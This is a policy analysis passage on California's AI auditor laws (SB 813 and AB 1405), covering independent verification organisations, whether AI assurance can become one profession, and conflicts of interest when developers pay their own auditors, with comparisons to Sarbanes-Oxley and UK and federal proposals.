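SB 813 creates a second, optional status, the IVO, for auditors that the agency recognises as expert in assessing the risks of an AI system or model and in choosing the methods for doing so. Applicants must submit their qualifications and their proposed benchmarks and methods. The agency must convene working groups on standards and criteria that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and must report the groups' findings to the legislature. It must also write procedures for suspending an IVO, for instance over a conflict of interest or a lapse in cybersecurity.

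The version of the bill that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection examined in July would have set up a seven-member commission to write two kinds of standard for AI systems. A minimum standard would have tested whether a system complied with California law, and an advanced one whether it was substantially safer than the law required. IVOs would have applied the advanced standard, which would have made them "effectively super-auditors", in the committee's words. Trade associations for technology companies opposed the bill. The final law includes neither the commission nor the standards. The Senate accepted it by 37 votes to none.

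The agency will therefore set criteria for the assessors but not for what they assess. Alder, the invented developer whose virology test has a faulty answer key, does not have to hire an IVO. A good IVO would have the expertise to find the mistakes in the key, but those mistakes would not violate any state standard.

Developers that expect lawsuits may still have a reason to hire an IVO. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can consider an audit done to a standard identified under SB 813, although the audit doesn't decide the case.

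SB 813's definition of an IVO is also hard to reconcile with a later clause. The bill defines an IVO as an AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who conducts covered audits, which concern compliance with state law. Under the later clause, however, an IVO need not do compliance audits to register. The clause may be there so that an organisation that only tests models for danger can qualify, which would be sensible.

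### Can one profession do all this?

A California statute partly answers the question of whether AI assurance should become a profession. *Going pro?* (2025), a joint study by the CDT and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, examined the same question. The researcher Elliot Jones told Lawfare that the people who would belong to this profession disagree about whether an audit is a kind of evaluation or an evaluation is a kind of audit.

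Their skills overlap even less. A bias auditor needs to know statistics and employment law. A certifier has to know how to interview staff and check records, and someone testing a frontier model may need a doctorate in virology or years of experience breaking into computer networks. An examination that all of them could pass would have to be so general that a client would learn very little from the result.

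A virologist and a statistician could still share a code of conduct. Both should refuse to audit their own work, keep their evidence, admit what they did not examine and protect staff who report misconduct. Most of AB 1405 consists of such rules, so it can apply to people with very different expertise. Medicine combines common duties with separate specialist qualifications, and AI assessment could do the same. The register already records which laws auditors audit under. If it also recorded which kinds of risk they had shown they could assess, a developer worried about biological weapons would be less likely to choose an auditor who specializes in hiring software.

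The California Chamber of Commerce argued that the state was starting too early. Its representative, Laura Bennett, told legislators that the field lacked objective standards and professional frameworks for judging auditors, and warned that a registry without clear standards "will promote inconsistent or questionable audit quality", Citizen Portal reports. The final law partly confirms her point, since it requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards only to the extent that appropriate ones are available, and for frontier models they mostly are not.

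Waiting also has drawbacks, because companies are already hiring auditors and citing their work. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to manage risks while giving government the means to verify their claims. It concludes that California needs a stronger evaluation and assessment ecosystem. A register would at least show who is doing this work and what methods they use. The SB 813 working groups also have the two years before the register opens to identify standards, though their task is to set criteria for IVOs, not for every registered auditor.

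The British government chose a more gradual approach. Its roadmap for third-party AI assurance, published in September 2025, planned for a group of professional and standards bodies to first write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and later work towards professional certification or registration. The roadmap also treats assessors' poor access to information as a separate problem. AB 1405 does not solve this problem, and certification adds little if an assessor can't see the relevant records.

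Cost could also determine who joins the profession. The Senate Committee on Appropriations (2025), in *AB 1405*, reported the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The final version differs, and fees need not cover the whole amount. But if 100 auditors split $5 million a year equally, each would pay $50,000. A large accounting firm could easily afford that, but a university laboratory or a small charity might stop doing covered audits.

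### When the client pays

In most audits, the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who reports a serious fault may lose next year's contract, and other companies may hire someone more agreeable. This can affect the result even without bribery, because auditors constantly make judgements that could reasonably go either way, such as whether a departure from a framework is "material". An auditor who wants to keep a client can decide each of them in the client's favour.

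Enron is the usual example of the risk in auditors depending on their clients for income. In 2000 the company paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing its accounts and about $27 million for other work, and challenging Enron's managers would have put both sums at risk. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Companies still paid their auditors, but a committee of independent directors now had to appoint them, rather than the managers whose work they checked. The Act also barred auditors from selling many other services to the same client, required the partner in charge to change every five years and created a public board to inspect auditors' work.

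California has adopted only part of this. AB 1405 stops auditors from reviewing systems they helped to build, but it doesn't generally ban them from selling other services to the client or require them to rotate. Reasonable pay for an audit does not by itself count as a conflict of interest. If a firm earns $1 million of its $4 million annual income from auditing one developer, the law doesn't make clear whether that dependence would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement.

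AB 1405 does not provide for routine inspections. The agency may investigate reports of misconduct, but the person most likely to see an audit is the client, who is unlikely to complain that it was too lenient. The protection for employees who report their own firm will therefore matter a great deal. New York City also relied mainly on complaints to enforce its law on hiring tools, and received very few.

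SB 813 is slightly stricter about payment. An IVO may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. A company therefore can't pay a bonus for a clean report, but it can still pay for an unfavourable one in full and hire a different IVO the next year. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, argues that audits need funding independent of the organisations being audited. Charitable funding is one way to provide this, though METR, which is funded that way, still depends on developers for access.

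The Assembly committee's analysis describes another protection, which Anthropic proposed in June 2026. Developers would have to engage a qualified evaluator with no financial interest in them. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the most capable models and publish a review, including any disagreement with the developer's main claims and any concern about the developer's conduct during the review. Publishing the review could encourage honesty more than a rule on fees would, because other experts could notice if it was too generous, but the developer would still choose the evaluator.

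A developer's power to choose and dismiss its auditor probably does more harm than the payment. If a public body assigned the auditor, the developer could still pay the auditor without gaining any influence over next year's appointment. But the public body would need to know which of the few qualified organisations suited each developer, and a poor choice would waste months.

On 7 December 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who also wrote AB 1405, introduced a bill that would take this approach. Her office's summary, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), describes evaluators the state would assign to work inside large frontier developers. The bill counts a developer as large if it spends more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. Unlike the revenue thresholds in SB 53 and the Illinois law, this would cover a well-funded start-up with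 little revenue. Developers would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk both before using it internally and before releasing it.

According to the Transparency Coalition, Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study and recommend a system for licensing IVOs, and legislators could have a bill to consider in early 2027. A federal law might block some of these state plans. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a draft that would override, for three years, state laws specifically regulating the development of AI models, and reports that it could conflict with some of the testing requirements California is now proposing.
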